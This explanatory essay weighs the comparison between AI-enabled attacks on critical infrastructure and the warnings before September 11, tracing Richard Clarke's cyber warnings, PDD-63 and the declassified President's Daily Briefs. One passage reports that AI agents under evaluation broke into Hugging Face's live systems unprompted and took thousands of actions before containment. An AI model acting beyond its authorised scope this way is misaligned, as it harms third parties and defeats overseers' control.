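# AI-Enabled Cyberattacks on Critical Infrastructure and the Comparison with the Warnings Before September 11

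## The argument and the terms it uses

On August 31, 2026, Rick Crawford, the Arkansas Republican who chairs the House Intelligence Committee, spoke at the memorial in Pennsylvania where one of the four airliners hijacked on September 11, 2001, crashed. "The next strategic attack against the United States may not involve hijacked airplanes," he said. He said it might begin in cyberspace, target the power grid or the telecommunications system, and involve artificial intelligence. His committee had come to the memorial to approve a review of what the government had learned since 2001.

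Crawford's remark summarizes an argument that many current and former US security officials now make. Al-Qaeda, Osama bin Laden's jihadist network, killed 2,977 people on September 11. The United States was unprepared, although some officials had warned for years that the group meant to strike. They see an AI-enabled attack on power, water, finance or hospitals as the same sort of danger today, one that people can see coming but governments are not acting on.

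People who make this argument most often cite Richard Clarke, a career official who worked on the National Security Council staff under three presidents. In May 1998 Bill Clinton appointed him to the new post of National Coordinator for Security, Infrastructure Protection and Counter-Terrorism. The White House's *Combating Terrorism* (1998) explains that the coordinator would oversee policy on both terrorism and the protection of critical infrastructure, partly because officials expected terrorists to try attacking the economy through its computers. For about three years, Clarke therefore warned the government about both bin Laden and hackers. He left government in 2003 and later developed the Cassandra coefficient with R. P. Eddy, a checklist for judging whether an unheeded warning deserves attention.

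### Infrastructure and attacks on it

Critical infrastructure means the systems a society cannot do without for long, such as power, water, communications, finance, transport and health care. The US government sorts them into 16 sectors. Private companies own much of this infrastructure, which makes warning harder. In the White House's *Press Briefing by Richard Clarke* (1998), Clarke said that the government could not build a defense for the power and telephone grids on its own, and that the companies running the grids would know far better than officials when someone was probing or attacking them.

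Operational technology is the part of a company's computing that controls physical equipment such as pumps, valves and circuit breakers. At a water utility, it sets the dose of chlorine, while the office network handles information such as bills. An intruder who changes the dose can make people ill, a more serious harm than the embarrassment and expense caused by stolen billing records. Attackers can also stop a service without touching the equipment. A hospital that loses its patient records may have to turn ambulances away even if all its ventilators work.

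Pre-positioning means gaining hidden access to a system in peacetime in order to disrupt it later. The intruder may do nothing for months or years after breaking in. The usual example is Volt Typhoon, Western researchers' name for a Chinese state operation inside American infrastructure networks. Paul Nakasone, who ran the National Security Agency and the military's Cyber Command for six years, said in The Record's *Paul Nakasone* that he did not take it for ordinary spying, because a water system holds no intelligence worth gathering. The House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the 9/11 Commission Report* (2026) refers slightly more cautiously to "potential" pre-positioning.

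An AI-enabled attack is a computer attack in which an AI model does a substantial part of the work, whether a person directs it or it acts largely alone. Both kinds have already happened. The Wall Street Journal's *AI Can Help Defend Against Cyberattacks* (2026) describes a spying campaign, disclosed by the AI company Anthropic, in which the attackers had AI carry out much of the intrusion. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was evaluating a swarm of its own agents (AI models that take actions on computers) when they broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being told to. They took more than 17,000 actions before Hugging Face contained them, and several days passed before OpenAI realized that the agents were its own.

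A case from Mexico is closer to the argument's subject, since neither of those targets was a power plant or a waterworks. The security firm Dragos documented the case, and the Small Wars Journal called it, in a May 2026 headline, the first strike on water infrastructure with help from a large language model, the type of AI behind chatbots.

A digital Pearl Harbor, or electronic Pearl Harbor, is a sudden computer attack that cripples a country's infrastructure. The phrase is decades older than today's AI, and such an attack would not have to involve AI. People often confuse it with an AI-enabled attack, which can be small. Officials who invoke September 11 usually have in mind a digital Pearl Harbor carried out with AI.

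### Warning and surprise

Strategic warning is notice that an adversary intends or is able to attack, without the time, place or method. Tactical warning is notice of a particular attack, specific enough to stop it. Frank Figliuzzi, a senior FBI agent in Miami in 2001, describes a strategic warning in Sampson and Figliuzzi (2026), *Gaining Clarity*. He recalls Cofer Black, the CIA's counterterrorism chief, telling a roomful of FBI managers a few days before September 11 that an attack was certain but "we just don't know where or when or how." A tip with the hijackers' names and flight numbers would have been a tactical warning.

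Strategic warnings can be fairly detailed. In July 1995, the US intelligence agencies circulated an estimate that predicted terrorist attacks inside the United States and named likely targets, including Wall Street, the Capitol, civil aviation and power grids. The 9/11 Commission, the independent panel that investigated the September 11 attacks, reviewed the estimate in *Foresight — and Hindsight*, a chapter of its 2004 report.

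Surprise, as the word is used in this subject, means an attack for which the victim was unprepared in timing, target, method or scale, even if some people had warned of it. The four can come apart:

- Timing: in December 1941 the United States knew that Japan was the likely enemy and how many aircraft carriers it had, but not that the planes would come on the morning of the 7th.
- Target: a government that has spent its effort on guarding the power grid finds that the attackers have gone for the food supply, one of the less protected sectors that Nakasone mentions in Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity*.
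- Method: in March 2001, according to the 9/11 Commission, Clarke warned that terrorists might set off a truck bomb beside the White House, and six months later they used airliners.
- Scale: emergency services that cope well with one hurricane at a time face damage of that order in every region on the same day.

A false alarm is a warning of an event that does not happen. This definition is much harder to apply when the warning included no date.

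### The four premises

Officials rarely lay the argument out in full. Set down in order, it runs as follows.

1. Before September 2001 the US government had warnings that it could have used.
2. Those warnings failed because institutions discount methods of attack that they have not yet met.
3. AI-enabled attacks on critical infrastructure are now in the position that al-Qaeda's plot was in then.
4. Acting before the first such attack costs less than waiting for it.

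The conclusion is that governments should prepare as if such an attack were coming.

The most complete statement of the argument is an essay by Jen Easterly, who led the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the US civilian cyberdefense agency, from 2021 to 2025. It appeared in August 2026 in the New York Times and again in the Oman Observer, as *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026). Her evidence for the claim about 2001 includes an FBI memo about an "inordinate number" of people of interest at Arizona flight schools, the news that two known al-Qaeda operatives had entered the country, and a steady run of classified reports of a coming plot. Some of these reports reached the president in the President's Daily Brief, a short daily summary of secret intelligence. "The information was there," Easterly writes, but she thinks nobody put the pieces together in a way that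 compelled a decision. This is a stronger claim than that strategic warning existed, because it implies that the pieces together would have given officials something they could act on.

The explanation in the second premise comes from the 9/11 Commission, which listed failures of policy, management and capability and "above all – a failure of imagination." The commission meant a failure to take seriously a kind of attack that fits no familiar category. Ben Buchanan, a professor at Johns Hopkins who testified to Crawford's committee, applied the phrase to AI and connected it to another failure, the scattering of information among agencies that did not share it. Easterly, whose list of ignored warnings also includes the Challenger space shuttle, the 2008 financial crisis and the Fukushima nuclear accident, gives a different explanation. She says institutions discount evidence because acting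 before danger is certain looks costly or alarmist. That would apply as much to familiar dangers, such as the tsunami that struck Fukushima, as to new ones. If she is right, the novelty of AI matters less than the second premise implies. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, sees a problem that arises even after a warning has been believed. He says in ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber* that the Defense Department has had its wake-up call about AI and now has to act on it.

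The third premise carries the history over to the present, and it contains two claims: that the danger is visible now, and that governments are discounting it. There is no shortage of strategic warning for its supporters to point to. Regan (2026), in *AI could breach government and business defenses in months, not years*, reported in June that an international alliance of intelligence agencies expected AI models able to launch major, defense-overwhelming cyberattacks within months. In August more than 100 signatories, OpenAI and Anthropic among them, put their names to an open letter about a "limited window" in which hospitals and companies could get ready, as CBS News reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window" to defend against AI cyber threats* (2026). Philip Bobbitt, who directed strategic planning on Clinton's National Security Council staff, went further and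 called an AI-designed attack on infrastructure predictable. (His words are quoted, with scorn, in Lawson (2026), *The 9/11 Lesson for AI?*; Sean Lawson, who has written a book on cyber-doom rhetoric, thinks that fears of this type helped to distract officials from al-Qaeda.)

Supporters disagree on what the attack would look like. Nakasone worries that a group could lose control of its AI agents, which would then hit a water system nobody meant to target. Easterly told Axios that she expects familiar tactics to evolve quietly, amplified by AI. In her scenario, the scale of the attack would be more surprising than the method, so the parallel with airliners used as missiles could not rest on the method being unfamiliar.

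How easy the fourth premise is to accept depends on what "acting" means. Easterly proposes a weekly council of AI companies and security officials, reporting to one accountable person in the White House, and says it would need no new agency or law. *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack*, from the think tank CSIS, recommends closer coordination between civilian agencies and the military and faster sharing of threat intelligence. These measures would cost little compared with the losses from a long blackout. Restricting AI models or rebuilding every utility's control systems would be harder to justify with the same premise, because either would cost far more and the loss to be avoided is just as uncertain.

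The conclusion is advice about preparation, not a forecast. Easterly says explicitly that people can accept it without believing a catastrophe is likely. A year without a catastrophe therefore does not prove that preparing was a mistake. But the argument then needs another way to tell which warnings justify the expense of preparing, and its supporters often rely on the record of the person giving the warning.

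### Clarke's two sets of warnings

Clarke's warnings about al-Qaeda came true quickly. On January 25, 2001, days after George W. Bush took office, he wrote to Condoleezza Rice, the new national security adviser, urgently asking for a cabinet-level meeting on the group. On July 5, less than ten weeks before the attack, he told a White House gathering of domestic agencies that something spectacular was going to happen soon.

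He also warned about computer attacks, but in the quarter century since, none has crippled the country's infrastructure. On December 7, 1998, the anniversary of Pearl Harbor, he told a conference that an attack by "information warfare" would be nationwide, would hit civilian infrastructure and industry instead of the fleet, and would be "much, much worse" than Pearl Harbor (USIS Washington File, *Excerpts*, 1998). Two years later, he urged the next president to better protect the government's computers, though he allowed that serious disruption of cyberspace might be improbable (CBS News, *Digital Pearl Harbor Warning*).

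The two sets of warnings also differed in content. Clarke could name al-Qaeda as the enemy and, by July 2001, say that its attack was close. He could do neither for computer attacks, as he told his audience in 1998. Satellites could not count an electronic enemy's forces as they could count battleships, he said, so he needed another way to persuade Congress to pay for a defense.

People who make the argument about AI often pass over this difference. They introduce Clarke as the man who was right about September 11 and then cite him on the power grid, which makes his warnings about computer attacks seem more credible. Bobbitt does something similar when, by Lawson's account, he prefaces his warning about AI by saying that he predicted September 11 in a 1999 memo. Having been right about a terrorist group is some evidence of good judgment, but it is weaker evidence of good judgment about computer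 attacks. Clarke also has a separate record on computer attacks, which readers can check.

That record is hard to judge because Clarke gave no date for his digital Pearl Harbor. The warning could not be counted as a false alarm at any point, and anyone who still expects the attack can say that it has not happened yet. People who warn of AI-enabled attacks today will be able to say the same, unless they give a date by which they expect one and say how large it would be.

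## Clarke's warnings about computer attacks before 2001

Jamie Gorelick, then the deputy attorney general, warned of an electronic Pearl Harbor before Clarke did. In July 1996 she told a Senate committee she hoped the country would not need one before it did something substantial. She reminded senators of this on October 4, 2001, at a Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs hearing published as *Critical Infrastructure Protection: Who's in Charge?* (2002). The committee had scheduled the hearing before September 11.

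A working group that Gorelick started led to the President's Commission on Critical Infrastructure Protection, which Clinton set up in the same month as her 1996 testimony. The commission studied how power, telephones, banks and transport increasingly depended on computers and on one another. In October 1997 it recommended that the government and the companies owning these systems cooperate more closely. Clinton responded in May 1998 with Presidential Decision Directive 63 (PDD-63), which created the national coordinator's job that Clarke filled. When Clarke began giving speeches about computer attacks, he was promoting a policy that the president had already adopted.

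### The speeches of 1998 and 2000

Clarke gave his reasons most fully on December 7, 1998, in the speech in which he called an information attack "much, much worse" than Pearl Harbor. According to the USIS Washington File, he said the country had become so vulnerable because companies in electricity, telephones, aviation, rail and banking had rebuilt their operations around computers over 20 years. Nobody had decided on this change, and Congress had never voted on it. Chief executives were noticing it only now because of the Y2K problem, a date-handling fault that threatened to stop older software working in the year 2000. Clarke reasoned that if a company could not survive without fixing Y2K, someone could also attack that company through its computers.

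Clarke's comparison with Pearl Harbor was mostly about recovery. The country had recovered from the 1941 attack because its factories were untouched, and a nationwide attack on industry would take that advantage away. Clarke gave no estimate of deaths or costs, although many listeners would take "worse than Pearl Harbor" as a claim about deaths.

Clarke also gave a motive for such attacks in an interview from about 1999, *Hidden Hazards Menace U.S. Information Infrastructure*, published by AFCEA, an association for military communications. His main worry was trapdoors, hidden ways into a system planted in its software or hardware. In his scenario, a foreign government or terrorist group might make a demand and, when Washington refused, use its trapdoors to cause chaos in one region of the country as a demonstration. Clarke thought several nations probably had the ability already, and that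 criminals and terrorists could have it soon. He pointed out that NATO had just bombed Serbia's power grid, transport and telephone system, and said an enemy could attack the same kinds of targets in the United States through computers.

Clarke gave his "digital Pearl Harbor" speech on December 8, 2000, at a computer security conference sponsored by Microsoft, while the presidential election was still unsettled. Threatpost (2011), a security news site, reconstructed it from press accounts. Clarke said the next president would learn that several nations had set up information warfare units, and that some of these were "doing reconnaissance today on our networks, mapping them." According to The Kurzweil Library's *Securing the Lines of a Wired Nation* (2001), a summary of a New York Times report, he also said a determined coalition of hackers could disrupt 911 service, air traffic control,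 rail networks and the centers that route electricity around the country.

The claim about mapping was the most useful part of the speech because it described something happening at the time that the government could look for. The claim about a coalition of hackers was much less useful to officials because Clarke named no group that wanted to do such a thing.

### The evidence behind the warnings

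In 1998 Clarke admitted that he could not measure the enemy's strength. As substitutes, he suggested studying the country's own weaknesses and using what he called the cockroach test, which means going into the kitchen at night, turning on the light and seeing what is there.

Clarke's main example of the first was Eligible Receiver, a 1997 exercise in which the Defense Department attacked its own computers to test whether the defenders would notice and how far the attackers could get. By his account, the defenders did not detect the attack for days. The attackers gained significant control of critical Defense Department computers using only unclassified techniques that anyone could find on the internet.

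It is debatable how much the exercise proves about power or water systems, because Clarke's summary covers military computers and mentions no power company or telephone network. Controlling a military computer does not show that an intruder could black out a city, which takes knowledge of the equipment as well as access. Clarke did not say how many computers the attackers took over or what they could have done with them, and he wanted to persuade Congress to pay for defenses. The finding about detection is easier to extend to civilian systems. If the Defense Department missed a staged attack for days, a water utility with no monitoring would probably have done no better.

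His second example was a real intrusion, Solar Sunrise, which took place in February 1998 as the United States was preparing to send forces to the Persian Gulf. Someone gained administrator control of more than 20 important logistics computers and copied thousands of passwords. At first only the Air Force noticed, because only it had monitoring systems on its critical computers. An Air Force captain then suggested asking the Army and Navy to check the same weak point, and they found that they had been hit too. Officials assumed for days that Iraq was responsible, but Clarke said the intruders turned out to be two 14-year-olds from San Francisco. He argued, fairly, that a determined enemy could do far more than two teenagers. But the case also shows how readily officials blamed a hostile state for an intrusion, which should make people more careful with the next such report.

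The cockroach test gave weaker evidence. Clarke said that whenever officials monitored a critical computer, they saw scores of attempted intrusions in a week and thousands in a month. He concluded that "we must assume" every critical computer system in the country was already vulnerable. But those counts did not show whether a bored student or a military unit was behind an attempt. Clarke also said he believed that trapdoors were already installed throughout the country. Nobody could have disproved this, because by his own account experts could not find a well-made trapdoor even in a dozen lines of code.

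Michael Vatis, who founded and first directed the FBI's infrastructure protection center, later sorted the attackers by type in *Cyber Attacks* (Vatis, 2002). He thought foreign militaries were perhaps the greatest potential threat, but many of his cases involved disgruntled employees, thieves and young hackers. In 1997 a juvenile with a home computer cut off telephone service to 600 customers around Worcester, Massachusetts, and disrupted the local 911 service. Vatis wrote that nobody had yet seen a significant case of terrorists using computers to disrupt infrastructure widely. Clarke had good evidence that outsiders could get into important systems, but much less evidence that anyone able to cripple the country in this way intended to.

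### What the government did about them

The government mostly did not ignore the warnings about computer attacks, although people who compare the two sets of warnings often say it ignored both. Under PDD-63, Clinton set out to protect the country's critical infrastructure by 2003. He told every federal agency to secure its own systems and name an official responsible for doing so. The directive also set up two offices under Clarke's general coordination. The National Infrastructure Protection Center at the FBI was to issue warnings and investigate attacks, and an office in the Commerce Department worked with industry on a national plan. Cha (2001), in *New Cyberspace Czar Pushes for Tighter Online Security*, reports that Clarke drafted a 159-page National Plan for Information Systems Protection. The government released it in January 2000.

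Companies set up information sharing and analysis centers, in which competitors tell one another about attacks. Clarke had told AFCEA that the government would regularly give these centers classified intelligence, which he believed was unprecedented. By October 2001, five centers were running, for finance, telecommunications, information technology, electricity, and oil and gas. Four more, including one for water, were in preparation.

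In the summer of 2001, these groups had to respond to the Code Red worm, a program that spread around the world by copying itself from one web server to another. Officials, software companies and industry groups worked out a defense together and publicized it. Sallie McDonald, whose federal office took part, told the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs that this had prevented serious harm to the internet. She was judging her own office's work, and Vatis quotes an estimate that Code Red still cost $2.62 billion worldwide. But the government would not have had the offices and contacts to respond in this way if it had ignored Clarke.

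Some members of Congress also took the danger seriously. Max Cleland, the Georgia senator who chaired the October hearing, said that a week before September 11 he had asked the chair and former chair of the Senate subcommittee on emerging threats which attack on the country was most likely. He said both ranked a biological or chemical attack first and a computer attack second, and he did not mention anyone naming hijacked airliners.

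The government did much less about money, authority and rules for private companies.

The FBI's center had about 110 people, but only 15 or so worked on analysis. In November 2000, according to Senator Robert Bennett, the FBI director wrote to Clinton's national security adviser, Sandy Berger, that other agencies did not recognize the center's mission and that it would be unable to provide analysis and warning without help in getting staff. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, found the center poor at strategic analysis, meaning predicting attacks. The center's director, Ronald Dick, told the senators that the auditors were right. The industry centers were often weaker still. Gorelick, by then an executive at the mortgage company Fannie Mae, said that they mostly had no funding, no permanent staff and "no real operational capability."

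The senators heard different answers to the question in the hearing's title, about who had authority. John Tritak, who ran the Commerce Department office, said that Clarke was the lead person on policy. Gorelick said that under PDD-63 the FBI was very clearly the lead agency. The two statements are compatible, since one concerned policy and the other operations, but Senator Susan Collins thought the answer seemed to be "Nobody is quite sure." Cleland, who had served on the committee for more than five years, told the three officials in front of him that he had not known they existed. He also doubted that Congress could summon Clarke, a White House aide whom it had not confirmed. Clarke said in his *Testimony Before the 9/11 Commission* (2004) that the 1998 directive had given him "all of the responsibility and none of the authority."

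Clarke did not want binding rules for private owners. He told AFCEA that federal regulation served only to enrich lawyers, and that the internet changed so fast that any draft rule would be years out of date before it took effect. "Trust market forces," he said. He expected insurers, auditors and stockholders to punish companies that neglected security. In October 2001, Tritak told senators that many companies had still considered the danger "too remote to affect day-to-day business decisions," and that executives had to justify security spending to shareholders with other concerns.

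Cha also reported that Clarke had trouble getting appointments with the heads of technology companies in the late 1990s. Berger remembered him coming back frustrated from meetings with industry groups. "It was like he was talking a foreign language," Berger told her. Private companies owned most of the systems he worried about, and they came closer to ignoring him than the government did. Clarke had also argued against regulation, the only tool that could have forced them to act.

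### The briefing in mid-2001

Clarke briefed Bush on cybersecurity in mid-2001 but did not brief him on al-Qaeda before September 11. Clarke and the Bush administration agree on this, but in 2004 they gave different accounts of what Clarke had asked for.

Clarke testified that he had requested a series of briefings on the issues in his portfolio, including counterterrorism and cybersecurity. He got the cybersecurity briefing in June. Officials told him that the terrorism briefing would have to wait until the administration had finished its new policy on al-Qaeda and cabinet members had met to consider it, which they did on September 4.

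The White House denied this in a rebuttal issued in March 2004, just as Clarke was promoting a book critical of Bush. It said Clarke could have briefed the president on any counterterrorism issue but never asked to, according to the text in NBC News' *White House rebuttal to ex-terrorism chief*. It said he asked to brief Bush only once, at the height of the terrorism alerts in June 2001, and chose to talk about cybersecurity. Dan Bartlett, a White House aide, told PBS much the same but dated the meeting less precisely, to the alerts of June and July, around the time of Bush's trip to a summit in Genoa.

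Neither account quotes the request, and both sides had something to gain, Clarke as an author and the White House in an election year. Clarke had sent an urgent memo about al-Qaeda in January 2001, so it is hard to believe that he thought the subject wasn't worth the president's time. But the White House was right that he was thinking about computer security. By June he had asked to leave counterterrorism for a new job he had proposed, dealing only with cybersecurity, and his superiors had agreed that he would start on October 1. He told the commission he was frustrated that the administration would not treat al-Qaeda as urgent. In the White House's *Press Briefing Scott McClellan* (2004), the president's spokesman confirmed that Clarke had suggested dividing the old job in two.

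The testimony shows that Clarke had arranged the new job months before the attacks, although Threatpost presents it as a result of them. Vice President Dick Cheney used the move against him, telling a radio host that Clarke had gone over to cybersecurity and "wasn't in the loop." Angry Bear's blog post *Cyber-Terrorism?* pointed out that this contradicted the White House's own rebuttal, which called Clarke the president's principal counterterrorism expert.

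On either account, the president heard Clarke's case about computers from Clarke himself, and his case about al-Qaeda only through other people.

### Critics in 2001 and 2002

Three weeks after September 11, Frank Cilluffo, who helped lead work on cyber threats at CSIS, told senators that al-Qaeda would stay with bombs. It had moved from car bombs to truck bombs, then to a boat and airliners, becoming more lethal each time. It used computers to communicate. Cilluffo knew of only one official case of terrorists attacking through computers, in which the Tamil Tigers, a Sri Lankan separatist group, disabled communications at embassies in three capitals. Governments had more skill, he said, but they used it to steal secrets, and a spy who crashed a system would give away a valuable method. He expected terrorists to turn to computer attacks eventually, perhaps in the time of bin Laden's grandchildren.

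The argument about spies is strongest in peacetime. In a war, a government might decide that the damage was worth losing its access, and Vatis expected that foreign militaries might attempt such attacks in future conflicts.

Cha found in November 2001 that many people in industry accepted that an attack could disrupt online shops and email but thought it unlikely to be catastrophic for anything else. Clarke answered that failures spread from one system to another. He cited a campfire in New Mexico that had set off a gas pipeline explosion. Power plants in Southern California ran short of gas and shut down, the West Coast ran short of electricity, and some chip factories in Silicon Valley closed temporarily. Clarke wanted Congress to pay for a research center to study how failures spread in this way. His example shows that a failure in one system can affect others hundreds of miles away, but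 the resulting shortage and temporary closures were much less severe than the collapse he was warning about.

Skeptics were blunter by August 2002, when Fisher (2002), in *How Real Is the Threat?*, reported that a growing number of security specialists considered the threat of cyberterrorism "remote at best." Scott Blake, a vice president at the security company BindView, argued that terrorists want pictures on television, which they would not get by knocking out a stock exchange's computers, and that systems recover much faster from a computer attack than from a physical one. When attackers flooded Amazon, Yahoo and CNN with traffic in 2000, the sites were mostly back within about a day. An attack that damaged a generator or a pump, however, could take much longer to recover from than one on a website. Jack Reis, whose company sold security products and did much of its business with the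 federal government, thought that some of Clarke's language was "for effect" but that the systems were vulnerable.

Clarke grew more certain after December 2000, when he had conceded that a war in cyberspace might be improbable. In July 2002 he told the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas, "If a cyber-war comes—and come it will—we want to be prepared." No computer attack had crippled American infrastructure between the two statements. The main change was that terrorists had killed thousands of people by other means, which probably made every warning of disaster sound more believable, including to the people giving it. The journalist Declan McCullagh complained in 2003 that officials were treating hackers as the equals of terrorists. In a passage quoted by Threatpost, he listed the bombings of the previous 20 years and said hackers "had nothing to do with it."

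### How the warning changed after 2001

According to MIT Seminar XXI's *Richard Clarke Session Overview*, Clarke developed the country's first national strategy for cyberspace. The strategy, which Bush approved in 2003, left most infrastructure protection to private companies and voluntary partnerships. Clarke had recommended a similar approach in 1999. By 2002 he had begun to qualify that view, saying the government might have to step in if software companies did not improve their products.

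Around 2000, Clarke told AFCEA that owners must "assume the burden" of defending their own systems. By 2010 he no longer thought voluntary defense was enough. That year he published *Cyber War* with Robert Knake, and in a radio interview carried by Michigan Public he described attacks that could cause long blackouts, blow up pipelines, stop trains and scramble financial records. He said the military was defending itself, but the Obama administration's message to pipelines, railroads and banks was "You're on your own." He said this approach would not work against sophisticated threats.

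Clarke's next book with Knake, *The Fifth Domain* (2019), corrected the earlier one. In an Aspen Public Radio interview, *A Look At The Vulnerabilities And Capabilities Of American Cybersecurity*, Clarke said that he and Knake had believed in 2010 that no company was safe from Russia or China, but that this was no longer true. The companies that succeeded spent 8 to 10 percent of their technology budgets on security and had a senior executive in charge of it. His example was NotPetya, malicious software that the Russian military released in Ukraine and that spread to other countries. It shut down some companies for weeks but left others it reached unharmed.

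Clarke had become more pessimistic about governments. American intelligence agencies had said publicly that Russia could affect the controls of the power grid and that China could do the same to gas pipelines. Clarke argued that each side would have a reason to strike first in a crisis. He now worried most about a war in which an enemy pushed a button and American weapons stopped working.

Clarke's view of the likely attacker changed more than once. In 1998 he could not say who it would be. In 2000 he pointed to the information warfare units of foreign states, in 2002 Fisher reported that he was warning mainly of foreign terrorists, and by 2019 he was talking about states again. Whether he was right about computer attacks depends on which warning is being judged. The one about states exploring American networks has a much better claim to be right than the one about terrorists.

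From the start, Clarke's warnings included artificial intelligence as part of the defense. One of his four requests in 1998 was for research on an AI program that could scan a computer's operating system as it ran, looking for trapdoors and other hidden code. He said people could not feasibly read the millions of lines of code themselves. He admitted that the proposal was "stretching what artificial intelligence has done."

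Both attackers and defenders can now use AI programs to find weaknesses in software. This was the subject of *Are Tech Outages a Warning of an AI Pearl Harbor?* (2026), a Council on Foreign Relations podcast episode released on December 2. The phrase "AI Pearl Harbor" borrows Clarke's old comparison, but Clarke did not make this forecast or the warnings about AI that Easterly, Nakasone and Bobbitt have given.

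## What US officials had been told before September 11

Readers can test the argument's first premise, that the government had warnings it could have used, by checking each warning for five details: the actor, the country, the method, the target and the date. The more of these details a warning contained, the closer it came to being tactical.

More of the record is public now than when the 9/11 Commission reported in 2004. On September 11, 2026, the CIA declassified 71 items from the President's Daily Brief, the earliest from February 1998 and the latest from the day after the attacks. In 2001 each brief contained six to eight short articles, and only a handful of senior officials received it, according to *The System Was Blinking Red*, a chapter of the Commission's report. Clarke received only a less detailed version, which went to a larger group.

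### The briefs of 1998 to 2000

In July 1998, CIA briefers thought it "plausible" that bin Laden gave a high priority to attacks inside the United States, according to the Associated Press' *CIA releases dozens of presidential daily briefs on bin Laden and al-Qaida* (2026). On August 7, al-Qaeda bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania. In an item dated September 10, 1998, CIA analysts had no conclusive information about future attacks, as The Jewish Press' *Declassified 1998 CIA Document Warned of Possible Plane Attack* (2026) notes, but they thought bin Laden would most like to attack the United States at home, in Washington. They added that the group behind the embassy bombings "may fly an explosive-packed airplane into a US city."

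Clinton's officials had therefore been told of an actor, a country and a method three years in advance, but not of a date or a target more exact than a city. The 9/11 Commission traced this report to someone who walked into an American consulate in East Asia, and found that nobody had corroborated it. The report was also only partly right about the method. Guards who expected a plane full of explosives would have searched cargo or watched small private aircraft, but the September 11 hijackers boarded as passengers and relied on the planes' own fuel.

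On December 4, 1998, President Clinton received an item titled "Bin Ladin Preparing to Hijack US Aircraft and Other Attacks," which the Federation of American Scientists has posted. The analysts wrote that some members of bin Laden's network had received hijack training. One source said that two members of the hijacking team had evaded security checks during a trial run at a New York airport, and that the hijacking might take place before Ramadan began on December 20. The purpose was to trade hostages for Omar Abdel Rahman, an Egyptian cleric in an American prison, and other prisoners. The analysts added that no group directly tied to al-Qaeda had ever hijacked an aircraft, and that bin Laden might be considering other operations, such as shooting planes down with missiles.

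This was the most detailed of the 1998 warnings about aircraft. Officials had prepared for December 20, but the date passed without a hijacking. The plotters may have given up, postponed the plan or never had one.

News reports in 2026 sometimes treated the two items as one. The summary under the headline of Israel National News' *1998 CIA memo warned Clinton of Bin Laden plan* (2026) describes a single memo about a "hijacked, explosive-packed commercial airplane." The analysts had written in September about a plane with explosives, without mentioning hijacking, and in December about hijackers who wanted to bargain. Neither item described hijackers flying an airliner into a building.

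Clinton's officials also read about chemical, biological and radioactive weapons. The CIA's *71 Declassified 9/11 related President's Daily Brief products* lists 33 items from 1998 and 1999, of which five have titles about weapons of mass destruction or "unconventional" weapons and only one has a title about hijacking. In July 1998 the briefers noted bin Laden's interest in chemical and biological agents. Later items covered his search for material for dirty bombs (ordinary explosives packed with radioactive material). The Associated Press reported that in early 2001 Bush's briefers were still writing about al-Qaeda's crude experiments with biological agents.

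The CIA chose which items to release, so these numbers may not be representative of everything the presidents read. But someone who took the briefs seriously had at least as much reason to prepare for a chemical or biological attack as for a hijacking. The two senators who ranked such an attack first when Max Cleland asked them a week before September 11 shared the CIA's concern.

Hints about targets were just as scattered. In a March 2000 assessment, analysts cited a seized manifesto whose writer proposed attacking either landmarks such as the Statue of Liberty, without killing anyone, or populated places, including skyscrapers, airports and nuclear power plants. The CIA had received a more specific report that February, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified records. It said bin Laden's followers planned to attack President Clinton's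 plane with missiles if he visited Pakistan. Because the report specified the attackers, country, method, target and occasion, the people guarding the president could act on it directly.

### What the 2026 release changes

Sixty-nine of the 71 items were new to the public, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New CIA files reveal Bill Clinton warned of bin Laden threat*. The other two are presumably the hijacking item of December 1998 and the brief of August 6, 2001, since the government had released both in 2004.

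The main new information in the release is that the September 1998 warning about a plane packed with explosives went to readers of the President's Daily Brief. The commission had called it a "threat report" without disclosing who received it. The idea of an aircraft as a weapon had therefore reached the top of the government under Clinton, although nobody has established whether Clinton himself read the item. In May 2002, Rice told reporters she did not think anybody could have predicted that terrorists would use a hijacked airplane as a missile. In 2004, she told the commission that she should have spoken only for herself, because she had not seen the earlier reports. The release supports that correction and makes her original statement look weaker, though the 1998 analysts had not predicted a hijacking of that kind either.

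The documents otherwise leave the older account unchanged. The Associated Press found nothing new in them about how al-Qaeda planned the attacks. The CIA presented them as evidence that its analysts had tried to warn of bin Laden's plots "despite sparse, vague, and imperfect information." The agency has an interest in showing that it gave warning, but its description of the information fits the items quoted so far.

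The release is also incomplete. The Jerusalem Post reported that at least 18 briefs mentioned bin Laden in 2001, but the commission counted more than 40 articles related to him between January 20 and September 10. Many released pages are partly blacked out. On the same day, the National Archives published a separate intelligence summary from the President's Daily Brief. The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Long-Sought 9/11 Records Now Declassified and Available to the Public* (2026) describes that summary's publication as the result of nearly two decades of lobbying by the board.

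### Clarke's memo and the dispute with Rice

Clarke sent Rice his memo five days after Bush's inauguration. He wrote that "we urgently need" a "Principals level review on the al Qida network," meaning a meeting of cabinet members. He wanted them to decide whether al-Qaeda was a first-order threat or a more modest worry. He also wanted early decisions on secret aid to the Northern Alliance (the Afghan militia fighting the Taliban), aid to Uzbekistan, and a response to the October 2000 bombing of the destroyer USS Cole, which had killed 17 sailors.

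He enclosed a strategy paper with the memo, in which he warned that al-Qaeda had a presence in the United States. As evidence, he cited two naturalized Americans in a Jordanian cell, and a suspect in the embassy bombings who had told the FBI about an extensive network of "sleeper agents." The 9/11 Commission found that he was relying on past cases and had no new reports of a threat. Rice could learn from the memo who the enemy was and that it had people in the country, but not what they would do, where or when.

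In 2004 Clarke and Rice gave the commission very different accounts of the next seven months, though they agreed on the main dates. Clarke asked for the cabinet-level meeting in January 2001. Deputies, the officials one rank below cabinet members, discussed al-Qaeda policy on April 30. The cabinet members met on September 4.

Clarke testified on March 24 that he had asked for a cabinet-level meeting at once, but that the new administration had refused to hold one until the deputies had worked on the subject. He said this delayed the meeting by months. In his view, the administration treated terrorism as important but not urgent in its first eight months.

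Rice testified on April 8 that Clarke had given her a set of ideas and a paper mostly about what the Clinton administration had done, but not a plan. She had kept Clarke's team in place and asked her staff for proposals. She wanted a broader strategy that would eliminate al-Qaeda instead of gradually weakening it, which also required a new policy toward Pakistan and Afghanistan. She said Clarke had mentioned the sleeper cells but had not recommended doing anything about them.

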